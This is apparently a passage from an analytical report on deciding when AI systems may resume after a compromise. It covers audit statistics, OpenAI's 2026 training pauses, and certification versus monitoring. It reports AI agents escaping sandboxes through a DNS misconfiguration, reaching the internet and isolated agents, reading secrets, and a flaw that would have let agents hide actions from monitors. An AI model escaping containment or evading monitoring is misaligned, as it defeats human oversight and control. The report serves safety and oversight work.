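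An operator can estimate what a clean audit is worth if it has three numbers: the chance of a fault before the audit, the share of faults that the audit finds, and the share of sound systems in which it raises a false alarm. Let these be r, d and f. After a clean result, the chance that a fault remains is

r(1 − d) / [r(1 − d) + (1 − r)(1 − f)]

Suppose 20% of systems have a fault (r), the audit detects 60% of faults (d), and it raises a false alarm on 5% of sound systems (f). Out of 1,000 systems, 200 have a fault, and the audit misses 80 of them. Of the 800 sound systems, 760 pass. So 840 systems pass, and 80 of them, about 9.5%, have a fault, which is about half the original rate. The audit raises an alarm on the other 160, of which 120, or 75%, have a fault.

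A second audit helps only if it can find faults that the first one missed. The table shows the effect of further clean results when the operator begins with the same 20% estimate.

| Audits that found nothing | Chance that a fault remains |
|---|---|
| One audit | 9.5% |
| Two with the same blind spots | 9.5% |
| Two, where the second finds a quarter of the faults that the first missed | 7.7% |
| Two independent audits | 4.2% |
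| Four independent audits | 0.8% |

Two companies that run the same scanner on the same weights are closer to the second row than to the fourth, even if the companies are unconnected. An operator gets more from methods that fail for different reasons, such as a search of the training data and a test of the agent's behaviour. More audits also mean more false alarms. If each audit has a 5% false alarm rate, a sound system has about a 19% chance of at least one alarm in four independent audits.

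The results are only as accurate as the initial estimates. If investigators have confirmed that an attacker altered the training data, r might be 50%, and one clean audit would leave about a 30% chance of a fault. If the audit finds only 30% of real faults because they are subtler than the planted ones, a clean result lowers a 20% risk only to about 16%. Auditors should therefore report which kinds of fault they have shown they can find, so the operator can judge whether the fault it suspects is among them.

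### OpenAI's restart in August 2026

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. On 18 August it described the safeguards it was putting in place, including stronger sandboxes for any work that runs model-written code and network controls designed to stop one compromised service from opening a route to the internet. OpenAI also planned continuous simulated attacks and wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs before proceeding with the largest one.

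These conditions were sensible, but OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for them, such as a minimum number of escape attempts or a maximum rate of unauthorised actions. It also had not yet published its full account of the intrusion. Fortune therefore found it difficult to say whether the new protocols were adequate.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it announced that the new requirements were in place, but named no outside body that had confirmed this. It kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, which suggests it was still deciding on each piece of work separately.

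About three weeks after the restart, an agent in a training task escaped to the internet through a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses. It then queried a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. The incident shows that a check made at the restart can soon be out of date. It doesn't prove that the surroundings were unsafe on 28 August, because somebody may have introduced the mistake later.

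The monitoring worked better than the containment. It flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In OpenAI's reconstruction of the Hugging Face intrusion, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, but that is weaker evidence than a real alert because the reconstruction was made with hindsight.

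### The second pause and the restart in October

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, during another pause in training its most capable models. The paper gives guidelines for deciding when such training may continue. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as in those industries, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

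Some of the guidelines would produce better evidence for a restart. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants developers to attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints from the training run, so that the test matches the ability of the model being contained. OpenAI also wants them to store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company that followed them fully would still need other grounds for returning a model to customers. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought full implementation would be far ahead of current practice but was unsure whether it would be enough.

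OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. Before the restart, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environment. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions.

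This was a serious test, because it found faults that nobody had known about. But OpenAI reports only that the tests revealed no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. There may still be routes that take more effort, or routes that the monitors would notice. Finding several new flaws in a few days is also some reason to expect more.

One of those flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but had not released a new version. Any organisation that checked its copy against the fingerprint of the latest release would have found a match and still been running vulnerable software.

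Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies how to control AI systems, ran a pilot review of some of OpenAI's safeguards. They found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

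By 18 November OpenAI had made some of these arrangements permanent. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that frontier training runs without live internet access, and that a model needs a safety review before internal use and again before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both bodies belong to OpenAI or the foundation that controls it, so they can refuse a restart but can't give outsiders an independent view of the evidence.

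Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that it had decided to do so independently of any safety incident. If so, ending the delay did not mean that Anthropic had judged anything to have recovered. OpenAI, by contrast, presented its own pause as a safety decision that set it back against competitors, and that it made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Shared conditions for resuming work would reduce the competitive disadvantage for a company that pauses.

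### Certifying a recovery or monitoring it

One view is that a recovery should end with a certificate. The operator states what it has shown, an independent body examines the evidence, and the system stays off until that body agrees. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The advantage is that the operator must make definite claims that others can check and reject. OpenAI's August conditions would have been easier to assess in that form.

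Certification also creates work after the restart, because the certificate applies only to the context that the certifying body examined. If the retailer later gives its assistant a new tool, changes its prompt or trains it on another month of conversations, it has to work out which claims the change affects and renew the evidence for them. A retailer that updates its assistant monthly would need either a very fast certifying body or a certificate that permits certain changes in advance, as the FDA's plans for medical devices do.

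Frontier models also have no established body to issue such certificates. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to develop good practice with companies, which could later inform formal standards, but the British institute doesn't seek to impose requirements. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Its approval will mean little unless it has authority over its founders. OpenAI has also proposed that companies prove their safeguards are sufficient whenever a model passes a set level of ability, but did not specify who would enforce this.

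The opposing view is that nobody can certify the absence of a hidden fault, so an operator should return a system to service, monitor it closely, and stop it again if necessary. The cryptographic theorem and the problem of test recognition support this view, as does the September incident, in which monitoring caught an escape that the checks before the restart had not prevented.

Monitoring works only if people can act before serious harm occurs. Agents at OpenAI read 956 secrets in about five and a half hours on 19 July 2026. At that pace, they would have read about 50 in the 18 minutes it took a person to begin reviewing the September alert. A single wrong dose or leaked document can cause harm in seconds, so in such cases the operator has to block the action in advance or have a person approve it first.

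The monitors also need testing, since the vulnerability that METR and Redwood found would have hidden actions from them. Business Standard reports that in October OpenAI described testing its monitoring against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable it. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so this testing has to continue. A monitor that caught most faults in the old version may catch fewer in its replacement.

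The disagreement is smaller when each view is applied to the claims it suits.

| Claim | What a certificate can state at the restart | What the operator has to do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The files are the intended ones | Every fingerprint matches a trusted record | Repeat the check on running machines and after each update |
| The surroundings are clean | A named team tried stated routes of attack and failed | Watch for unexpected connections, new accounts and attempts to use old keys |
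| The known fault is gone | The failure rate is below a stated limit on stated requests | Measure the rate in live use, and test again after any further training |
| No related hidden fault remains | Stated audits found nothing, which leaves an estimated risk | Monitor actions, keep a fallback ready and audit again as methods improve |

Monitoring can also reduce how much certification an operator needs. In the earlier example, a compromise would cost £1 million an hour and an outage £10,000, so the operator should keep the system off while the chance of a fault is above 1%. One clean audit leaves a 9.5% chance, and getting below 1% would take four clean, independent audits. If monitoring and limits on the system's permissions reduced the possible harm to £100,000 an hour, the threshold would rise to 10%, and one clean audit would just be enough.

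That calculation depends on the monitoring staying in place. Monitoring is expensive, and the operator will be tempted to reduce it after a month without a detected fault. By then, a service with a million requests a day has handled 30 million. If monitoring catches one fault in ten, the operator can be 95% confident that faults occur less than once in a million requests, which may justify a lighter check on ordinary use. But the month gives no evidence of how the system responds to a trigger that nobody sent, so the operator should keep the limits on the actions that could do the most harm.
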